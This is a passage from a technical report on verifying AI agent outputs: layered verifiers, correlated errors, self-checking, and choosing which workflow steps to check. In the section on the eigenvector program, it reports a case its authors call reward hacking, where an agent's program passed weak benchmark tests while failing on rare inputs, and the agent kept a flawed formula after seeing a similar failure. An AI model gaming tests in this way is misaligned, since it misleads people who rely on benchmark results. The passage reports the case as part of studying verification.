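The agent ran only once per task in each condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance. On Terminal-Bench, 16 tasks were solved only with the verifier and six only without it. If the verifier had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 20. The verifier also made runs take about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not test the agent alone with the same amount of computing.

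#### What the verifier missed

The six pools in which the verifier failed to rank a passing run first fall into three pairs:

- **It trusted the agent's own work.** In one task, the agent had to recover a damaged database. The verifier compared the answer with the database that the agent had repaired, so any mistake in the repair appeared on both sides of the comparison.
- **It read the task too literally.** One task named three software libraries that the program could use. The verifier refuted the only passing run because it also imported `sys`, a standard part of Python.
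- **It could not run the decisive check.** One task required an image-recognition model that would not run in the test environment, so every candidate received the verdict "unverified".

A stronger verifier model corrected some other errors. In one case, the original model had accepted a wrong document ranking because it matched the one the agent had calculated. The stronger model noted only what the agent had reported and gave the verdict "partial". But it repeated the mistakes with the database and `sys`.

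#### The program that passed its tests

One task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a matrix (a grid of numbers) and the corresponding eigenvector. Multiplying the matrix by the eigenvector gives the same result as multiplying the eigenvector by the eigenvalue. For the program's results, the two products had to match to within a small tolerance.

For a matrix with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the agent's program used the eigenvector (b, λ − a), where λ is the eigenvalue. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers round very large numbers. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one in which a and b were both about −5.4 × 10²³, while c and d were less than 1 in size. The computer stored λ and a as the same number, so λ − a became zero. One side of the required equation then contained 0.53 where the other contained 0. An alternative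 formula and the standard NumPy routine handled the same matrix correctly.

The benchmark had given the program full marks. The benchmark's two correctness tests used the same random matrix for each size, and its speed test did not check the results. The tests covered too few cases, as in the programming problems that Stroebl and colleagues studied.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earned the benchmark's reward without doing the task properly. It could also be an ordinary bug that appears only in rare cases, although the agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and kept the formula.

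### Where a check gets its ground truth

The database mistake happened because the verifier took its standard of correctness from the work it was checking. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes verification autonomy levels, which classify checks by where that standard comes from and what a pass guarantees. The examples below apply the levels to a request to find every company with revenue above $50 million in a spreadsheet.

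| Level | Source of the standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own judgement | The model says that its list is correct |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the task | Code checks that every listed figure exceeds 50 |
| L2 | An independent source of truth | Code compares each listed figure with a confirmed value |
| L3 | A method that can settle one property completely | Code filters the whole spreadsheet and compares the lists |
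| L4 | A formal system that covers a whole class of problems | None for this task; a proof checker is one elsewhere |
| L5 | A method that can settle any property | Impossible |

Yin uses "completeness" to mean that no correct answer is missing, which differs from the definition above. An L2 check can confirm every company on the list without detecting that one has been left out. In one of Yin's mathematical tests, the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the model gave only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that answer, while solving the equation and comparing the full set of answers revealed the missing 0.

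Different parts of a system can have different levels. When a model translates a step into Lean, the proof check is L4 but the translation is L0. The rules that interwhen takes from a policy are L1, and proving their code correct does not change where the rules came from. The contract in Agent-as-a-Verifier depends on a model's reading of the task, while the results of running the finished program can provide independent evidence.

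A check at a higher level is not necessarily more accurate. Yin tested an L0 check, a safety filter in which a language model screens incoming messages, and it blocked every attack. In another experiment, a model solved all 20 mathematics problems by itself but only 13 to 16 when Yin added a system of formal checks, mainly because the model divided the problems badly. The classification also needs more testing. Language models that applied it agreed fairly well with one another but less well with Yin, and no independent people have tried it.

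For L2, Yin requires a source whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the system under test. A second language model does not qualify, because it may misread the same table in the same way.

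## Layering several verifiers on the same output

Layering means applying several verifiers to the same output and combining their verdicts. A second verifier is useful if it catches errors the first one misses or overrules the first one's false alarms.

### Ways to combine verdicts

There are four common rules:

- **Veto:** reject the output if any verifier objects.
- **Majority:** follow the verdict of more than half of the verifiers.
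- **Weighted vote:** give more reliable verifiers more influence.
- **Cascade:** use a cheap check to decide whether to call a costly one.

A veto works well when the verifiers cover different errors. Suppose five verifiers check company A's revenue figure, but only one checks its unit. If the unit is wrong, a majority vote accepts the figure by four to one, while a veto rejects it. The rules in interwhen work as a veto, and adding rules helped because the new ones covered new errors. A majority vote is better when the verifiers all look for the same errors, because a single false alarm can't reject a correct output.

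A weighted vote can use the same odds as the retry formula. For the verifier in the earlier examples, acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is right by 4.5. Rejection multiplies them by the false-rejection rate divided by the catch rate, 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. A weaker verifier that catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 30% of correct outputs multiplies the odds by 1.75 when it accepts and by 0.5 when it rejects.

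A filing step starts with odds of 19:1 that its output is right. If the stronger verifier accepts and the weaker one rejects, the odds become 19 × 4.5 × 0.5, or about 43:1, which is a 98% chance of being right. If the verdicts are the other way round, the chance is 81%. A veto rejects the output in both cases, whereas a weighted vote can accept it in the first and reject it in the second. Multiplying the odds is correct only if the verifiers make their errors independently.

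A cascade costs less than sending every output to the stronger verifier, but it misses more errors. Suppose a nearly free rule flags 90% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, and only flagged outputs go to the stronger verifier, which then runs on 23.5% of outputs. With unlimited retries, the ten-step filing job succeeds about 86% of the time at 1.3 times the cost of unchecked work. Sending every output to the stronger verifier raises the success rate to 89% but costs 2.3 times as much as unchecked work. The cascade succeeds less often because the wrong outputs that the rule fails to flag never reach the stronger verifier.

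### What a second verifier adds

If two verifiers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). More generally, if each verifier misses a share m of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent, and a correlation of 1 means the verifiers miss exactly the same errors. If each verifier misses 20% of errors and the correlation is 0.5, 12% of errors (0.04 + 0.08) get past both verifiers. When the first verifier misses an error, the second misses it 60% of the time, compared with 20% if the misses were independent.

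If any verifier can veto an output, false alarms accumulate, as they do across VeriMAP's checks. Two independent verifiers that each wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs will together reject 19% of them.

The table applies these rates to the ten-step filing job, with a new attempt after every rejection. The verifiers are independent except in the row with a stated correlation.

| Verifiers and rule | Errors missed | False rejections | Accepted steps that are right | Job finishes right | Attempts per step |
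|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 20% | 10% | 98.8% | 89% | 1.16 |
| Two, either can reject | 4% | 19% | 99.7% | 97% | 1.30 |
| Two, either can reject, misses correlated at 0.5 | 12% | 19% | 99.2% | 93% | 1.29 |
| Two, both must object to reject | 36% | 1% | 98.1% | 83% | 1.04 |
| Three, majority | 10% | 3% | 99.4% | 95% | 1.08 |

If two verifiers miss errors independently, adding the second cuts the job's failure rate from 11% to 3%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the rate falls only to 7%, at almost the same cost. When each check costs as much as an attempt and the second verifier runs only if the first accepts, the job costs about 3.7 times as much as unchecked work. Rejecting an output only when both verifiers reject it is worse than using one verifier, because an error then gets through if either verifier misses it.

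### Why verifiers miss the same errors

Two models may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. They may also share context, for instance if both prompts include the worker's claim that a figure comes from the 2025 column. They may also rely on the same faulty evidence. If the software that extracts text from a filing drops the column headings, no verifier that reads only this text can tell which year a figure belongs to.

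Some errors are also harder to detect than others, so even unrelated verifiers tend to miss the same ones. Suppose two unrelated verifiers each miss 5% of easy errors and 35% of hard ones, and half of all errors are hard. Each misses 20% of errors overall, but 6.25% get past both, compared with 4% if their misses were independent.

#### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. The hoped-for gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

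Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

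Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two tests. One program failed on only 97 tests, and on 94 of those a program from the other university also failed. If failures were independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one test.

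Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. The specification had already been used in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the shared faults.

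The experiment covered one small application, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to criticism from some of the method's supporters. The method's main drawback used to be the cost of writing each program several times. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), on the blog Shape of Code, reports that people have started to try it again now that language models write code cheaply.

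#### Models that make similar mistakes

Comparing the mistakes of two models requires a correction for accuracy, because two very accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An established measure, error consistency, calculates how much of the remaining room for agreement they use:

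(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, the result is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how confident each model is.

In one study, nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges accepted more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%.

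Goel and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.84 between a model's similarity to a judge and the scores that judge gave it, partly because capable models resemble capable judges. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. The remaining correlation does not prove that similarity causes higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

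In a comparison of 130 models, more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. So although better models make fewer errors, adding a second one as a verifier may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

#### How many votes a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effect on a whole panel. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that 100 people chose most often.

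The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and adding any number of similar judges could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

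The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related tests, the panel did worse than its best member. Giving more accurate judges more weight added only 0.2 percentage points, and asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more alike. Picking one judge from each model family did not help either, and Claude and Gemini, which are from different families, had the most similar errors of any pair.

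The nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. If a workflow accepted unanimous verdicts and sent every other item to a person, that person would have to review 681 items, and the workflow would still accept 29 wrong verdicts.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the most common human label was not always the only reasonable one. But the judges' errors were just as closely correlated when they chose the better of two responses, a task the panel got right 92.7% of the time.

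A panel can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on automatic labelling for e-commerce, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. They were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. The errors of judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for different families, so adding a model from a new family contributed more than adding a new prompt. A panel is also useful when the developer has no labelled data for finding the best judge.

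### When a model checks its own work

Self-checking is the extreme case of shared errors, because the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the mistake look correct. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested it with GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a program can check exactly:

- In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24.
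- In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour.
- In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange a set of blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names of objects and actions disguised.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged and criticized it. If that call rejected the solution, GPT-4 tried again with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second setup, an exact program replaced GPT-4 as the verifier and reported only whether the solution was right. The first three columns of figures show the share of 100 problems solved. The last two show GPT-4's error rates as a verifier, measured separately.

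| Problem | First answer | Checked by GPT-4 | Checked by a program | GPT-4's false acceptances | GPT-4's false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 7% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 19% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions and then usually replaced them with wrong ones. It accepted a smaller share of correct colourings than of wrong ones, so a colouring it approved was slightly less likely to be right than an unchecked one. In Mystery Blocksworld, its verdicts were right 80% of the time, but only because most of the plans it judged were wrong.

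False rejections explain only part of the drop in the Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues found that GPT-4's criticism often described errors that did not exist, which could misdirect later attempts.

Most of the exact program's benefit came from its verdicts rather than its feedback. Repeating the original prompt up to 15 times, until the program accepted an answer, solved 28% of the Game of 24 problems and 40% of the colouring problems. Detailed feedback made a large difference only in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%.

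#### Reasoning models

Newer reasoning models are instead too willing to accept their own wrong answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku and mathematics to factual questions. They measured how much accuracy would improve if a model kept answering until a verifier accepted an answer, the same limit as in the retry formula.

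Larger models rejected fewer correct answers, but models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. The reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, a little from a verifier in the same family, and the most from one in a different family.

One possible reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues also found that verification helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

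This is consistent with the SAFE experiment, in which small models gained from a separate verifier but not from checking their own steps. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain. For a filing workflow, a verifier from another model family is the safer choice, and code is better still for anything code can check.

### Votes on separate aspects

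Developers can also make verifiers differ by giving them different instructions. In *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025), each verifier is a prompted model that checks one aspect of an answer, such as its logic, calculations or units. Some give an immediate verdict, while others first restate the solution or go through it step by step. The paper's method, BoN-MAV, generates several answers and picks the one with the most approvals.

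Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 verifiers from two inexpensive models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. For each subject, they kept the combination that worked best on a separate set of questions. The table shows accuracy on 300 competition mathematics problems, with 16 candidate answers to choose from on each. The reward model is a trained scorer that rates whole answers.

| Model writing the answers | First answer | Majority vote | Reward model | BoN-MAV |
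|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.7% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.7% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.7% | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 76.3% |

BoN-MAV always improved on the first answer here, but it beat the other methods only for the two Gemini models. On 100 programming problems, it lowered GPT-4o's score from 94% to 92%.

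BoN-MAV needs many model calls. Generating 16 answers and checking each with ten verifiers takes 176 calls, compared with 16 for a majority vote. At small computing budgets, the verifiers leave too little computing for generating answers, and BoN-MAV does worse than voting. With 256 answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, BoN-MAV reached 69%, while voting and the reward model levelled off at around 61%.

Combining different verifiers usually worked better than running the best single verifier repeatedly. The combinations scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, but mostly by small margins. In the eighth, the repeated verifier scored higher, 55% to 49%.

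When verifiers' votes count equally, an irrelevant verdict can carry as much weight as a relevant one. In one example, a verifier had to check the unit conversions in a problem that contained no units. It found no errors and approved a wrong solution, which three of the other four rejected. A verdict of "unknown" would have been more accurate and kept the unit check out of the vote.

Lifshitz and colleagues also tested self-checking, using one model to write the answers and act as every verifier. GPT-4o mini's accuracy in mathematics rose from 69% to 76%. This does not contradict the poor results for self-checking in reasoning models, because GPT-4o mini does not reason at length before answering. Verifier mistakes also matter less when choosing among 16 answers than when accepting or rejecting a single one.

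### Weights from a few labels

Giving every verifier an equal vote works badly when some are much better than others. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), estimates how reliable each verifier is and weights its verdicts accordingly. It needs correct answers for only 1% of the questions, which it uses to estimate how often the model's answers are right, and it gets the rest of its information from how often the verifiers agree.

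Suppose that half of the answers are right, and that verifiers A and B each accept 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each accepts 55% of answers overall. Both accept the same answer 42.5% of the time, compared with about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) if their verdicts were unrelated, because both tend to accept the right answers. Verifier C accepts 55% of answers at random, so it agrees with A and B no more often than expected by chance. Even without labels, the pattern of agreement therefore shows that C is useless.

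Weaver converts every score into a pass or fail and drops the weakest verifiers. It then finds the acceptance rates that best explain the agreement across all pairs of verifiers, and combines the verdicts as in the weighted vote described above.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters to choose among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The chosen answers were correct 87.7% of the time, averaged across four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. A majority vote reached 72.2%, BoN-MAV 71.6%, and a simple average of ten leading reward models 69.1%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

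The calculation assumes that verifiers make their errors independently, given whether an answer is correct. If two verifiers share a misconception, they agree often, and the method can overestimate their reliability. Kohli tried an older technique that also infers reliability from agreement, and it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on the main test (70.7% against 72.0%).

Weighting may have helped so much more in Weaver because its verifiers differed more in ability. Their success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so identifying the good ones could help a lot. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so their main problem was shared errors, which new weights cannot remove.

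Weaver also takes a lot of computing. Applying 33 verifiers to 100 answers takes 3,300 checks per question, while a single answer from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, was right 86.7% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of the data for a task and tested it on the rest, so it would probably need retraining for a new kind of task.

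### A suite of fifteen checks

The systems above mostly choose among finished answers. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) applies layered checks to the individual steps of a working agent, IBM's CUGA. Its fifteen checks cover the following:

| What they examine | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the input follows the prompt's instructions, structure and format | 3 | Model |
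| Contradictions, poor examples and missing cases in the prompt itself | 4 | Model |
| Whether the output follows the prompt's instructions, structure and format | 3 | Model |
| Strange characters and excessive repetition in the output | 2 | Rules |
| Python syntax | 1 | Rules |
| Whether facts from the input stay the same in the output | 1 | Rules |
| Whether the stated reasoning matches the final action | 1 | Model |

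Seven of the checks examine the input or the prompt, where a fault can cause errors in many outputs. The rest are layered on the output. Simple rules can be valuable here because problems reading a step's output, such as malformed data, caused 38% of CUGA's task failures in production.

The Python syntax check is the second stage of a cascade. A lightweight detector first searches each output for patterns typical of Python, and the syntax check runs only if the detector finds some. Mulian and colleagues designed the detector to avoid mistaking ordinary text for code, so it misses some code, which then goes unchecked.

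On 24 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps, the suite detected problems in 64–88% of model calls. Many were harmless, because later steps still worked despite small departures from the instructions. If any verifier could veto a step, the workflow would have rejected most of its steps. Mulian and colleagues sort problems into critical, moderate and minor, and use the results to find faults in the system's design. A filing workflow could also respond according to severity, retrying a step if its output lacks a unit but only logging an unusual character.

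The researchers then rewrote CUGA's prompts for a different benchmark, using what they had learned. For example, they corrected sample answers that contradicted the instructions. The table shows the share of 204 web tasks that each model solved at least once in three tries.

| Model | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 46% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% | 42% |

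Fixing a prompt once takes much less work than catching the same error on every run. However, people chose and wrote the revisions, and the study did not compare them with revisions made without the fifteen checks, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks.

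## Choosing which steps to verify

Checking every step can cost more than the work itself, so developers often have to leave some steps unchecked. If the budget allows k checks in a workflow of n steps, the developer has to choose which k steps to check.

If all the steps were alike, it would not matter which ones were verified. Suppose each step of the filing job is right 95% of the time and any error makes the job fail. Adding three verifier blocks, with the catch and false-rejection rates used earlier, raises the success rate from 60% to 67% wherever they are placed.

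Now suppose the three extraction steps each fail 12% of the time and the other seven steps each fail 2% of the time. The average failure rate is still 5%, and the unchecked job succeeds 59% of the time. Three blocks around the extractions raise the success rate to 79%, while three blocks around other steps raise it only to 62%.

The damage an error does also matters, because later steps repair some errors. When errors are rare, a check on one step rescues roughly

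q × d × c

of all jobs, where q is the chance that the step fails, d is the share of its errors that would spoil the final result, and c is the share that the check catches and the block corrects. If a step fails 10% of the time but later steps repair three quarters of its errors, it spoils 2.5% of jobs. A step that fails 4% of the time with no later repair spoils 4%, so it has the stronger claim to a check.

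### How far errors spread

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answer questions by combining several Wikipedia articles. An error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An error given to a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points.

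The choice of filing in step 1 resembles a shared input, because every later figure depends on it. The small effect of single-agent errors may not apply to the filing job, because some of the six workflows use voting or debate, where other agents can outweigh one that is wrong. In the filing job, a wrong revenue figure for company B always changes the total.

A step can also produce bad output only because its input was bad. To separate a step's own errors from those it inherits, Yu and colleagues measure how far each agent's work has declined from a normal run, then subtract the decline that earlier agents would explain. If the quality of step 8 falls by 0.5 on their scale and faulty extractions earlier in the workflow explain 0.4, only 0.1 counts against step 8. When they disabled one agent, this method identified it in 77% of tests, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output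 had changed most. With one repair allowed, the method raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%.

### Injecting faults to find vulnerable steps

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured how much damage errors at each step caused and used the results to decide which steps to check. Their system, from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin, also chooses a verifier for each checked step and continues the workflow while the check runs.

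To estimate a step's vulnerability, they:

1. Run the workflow normally and record the final answer. They turn off random variation in the models' outputs, so that it can't be mistaken for the effect of a fault.
2. Put a fault into one step.
3. Rerun everything that follows.
4. Measure how much the accuracy of the final answer drops.

A step's vulnerability is the average drop over many faults. About 53% of the faults replace the step's output with a wrong one, 29% change its instructions, and 19% remove information it should have received from earlier steps. These proportions come from an earlier study of how multi-agent systems fail in practice.

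Ro and colleagues collected more than 15,000 traces from over 100 workflows that a planning model wrote for instruction-following, mathematics and programming tasks. Final steps were the most vulnerable because no later step can repair their errors. First steps came next because misunderstanding the task can affect every later step. Errors in middle steps did the least damage, but middle steps that merged many inputs were more vulnerable than the others. The number of later steps that read a step's output made little difference.

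In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was another 67% of the run. This seems to conflict with the ranking, but Wang and colleagues recorded where faults arose, while Ro and colleagues measured the harm done by a fault they had inserted. Early steps can cause more failures overall if they go wrong more often, even if each error does less harm. Wang and colleagues also studied only failed runs, which excludes every run where the agents fully repaired an early mistake.

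Sherlock's vulnerability score therefore estimates d, the damage from an error, but not q, the chance of making one.

### Applying the placement rule

The placement rule ranks the final step first, then the first step, then the others by how many inputs they merge. The workflow checks as many steps from the top of this ranking as the budget allows.

In the filing workflow, step 1 chooses the filings and step 10 writes the summary, so they get the first two checks. Step 7 gets the third because it combines more inputs than any other middle step. It converts three extracted figures to millions, using the units from step 6. A check there could catch the mistake that turned company B's $45 million into $45,000 million.

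A verifier that sees only step 7's inputs can confirm that the conversion is right, but it would not necessarily catch that the model read the $110 million from last year's column. To find that error, it has to reopen the filing. If the extraction steps fail 12% of the time, as in the example above, Sherlock's three checks raise the success rate to 62%, compared with 79% for checking the extractions. A developer who has measured how often each step fails should therefore multiply that rate by the damage a failure there would cause, instead of relying on the step's position alone.

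A step's position is still a useful guide when those rates are unknown, for instance because a model writes a new workflow for each request. Sherlock's rule gave higher accuracy than placing checks at random or at even intervals when the budget and the method of choosing verifiers were the same.

### Choosing a verifier for each step

Sherlock can choose from several verifiers. The model that did the step can criticize and revise its own answer, or a larger model can supply the criticism. The workflow can also take a majority vote over several answers, have a judge compare answers from different models, or let the models debate before a judge decides.

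Ro and colleagues score each option by its utility,

U = P − λC,

where P is the gain in accuracy, C is the added cost and λ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost must buy. Suppose self-criticism adds 6 points of accuracy at the cost of two extra runs of the step, while a debate adds 8 points at the cost of ten. If λ is 0.5 points per run, self-criticism wins by 5 to 3. If λ is 0.1, the debate wins by 7 to 5.8.

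A small trained model predicts from the step's prompt which verifier will have the highest utility. Training compares each verifier's utility with the average for the same prompt, so the model learns which verifier suits a task rather than which tasks are easy to improve.

The choice of steps matters because, in the tests, a single check increased delay by up to 28.9 times and cost by up to 53.2 times, relative to running the step without verification. More expensive checks were not always better, and some lowered accuracy.

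In one comparison, a judge model was given several answers and either wrote a new one that reflected the majority view or picked an existing one that did. Picking takes less compute because the judge writes only a single token.

| Test | No verification | Judge writes a new answer | Judge picks an existing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions) | 74.5% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GTA (using tools) | 65.8% | 39.7% | 71.4% |
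| HumanEval (programming) | 60.8% | 65.2% | 76.2% |

Ro and colleagues attribute the poor results for new answers largely to the judge's training. The judge was trained to evaluate answers and often failed to follow formatting instructions, a problem that matters most when a tool has to read the output.

### Running ahead of the check

Even a well-placed check causes delay if later steps have to wait for it. Sherlock starts those steps immediately and runs the check in the background, much as Bhat and colleagues do in interwhen. If the verifier changes the output, the system discards the work that depended on the original and reruns those steps with the corrected version.

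Running ahead pays off when verifiers rarely change anything. The match rate, m, is the share of checked outputs that stay the same. It was commonly above 0.6 to 0.8 for instruction-following, programming and mathematics, but for some verifiers it fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 on tasks that use tools. The expected waste from running ahead is

(1 − m) × Σ (cost of running each later step + cost of checking it),

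where the sum covers the steps that can finish before the verdict arrives. The user can also set a limit on this spending.

Suppose the check on step 1 takes 35 seconds. Each later step takes 10 seconds and costs one cent, and steps 2, 3 and 4 have no checks of their own. All three can finish before the check on step 1 does. With a match rate of 0.8, the expected waste is 0.2 × 3 cents, or 0.6 cents. If each of the three steps also had a two-cent check, the expected waste would be 1.8 cents.

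Waiting for the verdict before starting step 2 would take 65 seconds: 35 for the check and 30 for the three steps. Running ahead takes 35 seconds if the system keeps the output and 65 if it has to roll back, for an average of 41 seconds. With a match rate of 0.1, the average would be 62 seconds and the expected waste 2.7 cents, so most workflows would do better to wait.

#### Deciding whether to roll back

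Sometimes a verifier only rewords an answer, and the later work based on it is still good. Asking another model whether the two versions mean the same thing takes two or three seconds, so Sherlock uses a text comparison that takes less than 0.05 seconds. The comparison, ROUGE-L, scores the two versions by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. If the score is above a threshold, Sherlock keeps the later work.

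Ro and colleagues tested how often ROUGE-L gives a higher score to a pair of equivalent answers than to a pair that differ in meaning. It did so 83% of the time for instruction-following and 88% for tool use, but only 56% for code and 35% for mathematics, where guessing would score 50%. None of the other comparisons they tried was reliable for code or mathematics either, so Sherlock rolls back after every revision in those two domains.

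A filing workflow should do the same for its figures. "Revenue was $215 million" and "revenue was $225 million" are almost identical as text, but later steps can't use one in place of the other.

#### Results and limits

Across three benchmarks, Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same workflows without verification. Its verification cost was 26.0% lower than AFlow's. AFlow searches for a good workflow by adding modules such as debate and testing the results.

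Running ahead cut the average time to a fully checked result by 21.9% for instruction-following, 30.6% for mathematics and 48.7% for programming. The savings were less dependable in mathematics, where the 99th-percentile time (which only the slowest 1% of runs exceed) fell by just 5.5%.

The main model in these tests was Llama 3.1 8B, while one of the verifiers used a 70-billion-parameter model. Some of the accuracy gain may come from a stronger model helping a weaker one, as in the SAFE experiment. Late-2026 models make fewer mistakes, so checks can improve accuracy less, but continuing before the checks finish probably wastes less work. Sherlock also needs example workflows with known correct answers for each new domain.

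### Tests with newer coding agents

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested selective checking on a much stronger agent, MiniMax-M2.7, using the 500 software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. At each checked step, the agent proposed five actions and chose the best one. Another model classified the steps by phase.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
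| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00× |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39× |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68× |
| Making the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35× |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97× |
| Finishing the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29× |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32× |

Checking the final phase gave the best result, which fits Sherlock's ranking. But success rates ranged only from 75.0% to 76.6%, a difference of eight bugs, and each checking method ran only once. The methods differ much more clearly in cost than in success rate.

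Zou and colleagues then replaced fixed positions with a decision at each step. Their 4-billion-parameter verifier scores the action the agent proposes. The agent goes ahead if the score is high; otherwise it proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one. This is a cascade like those in the section on layering, and it can respond to a doubtful action at any step in the run.

With this method, MiniMax-M2.7 fixed 77.2% of the bugs while checking alternatives at 3.4% of steps, which raised the cost by 9%. A second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 72.6% to 74.3% at 13% extra cost, although the verifier had not been trained on its actions. The cost figures exclude running the small verifier, and the gains are only slightly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

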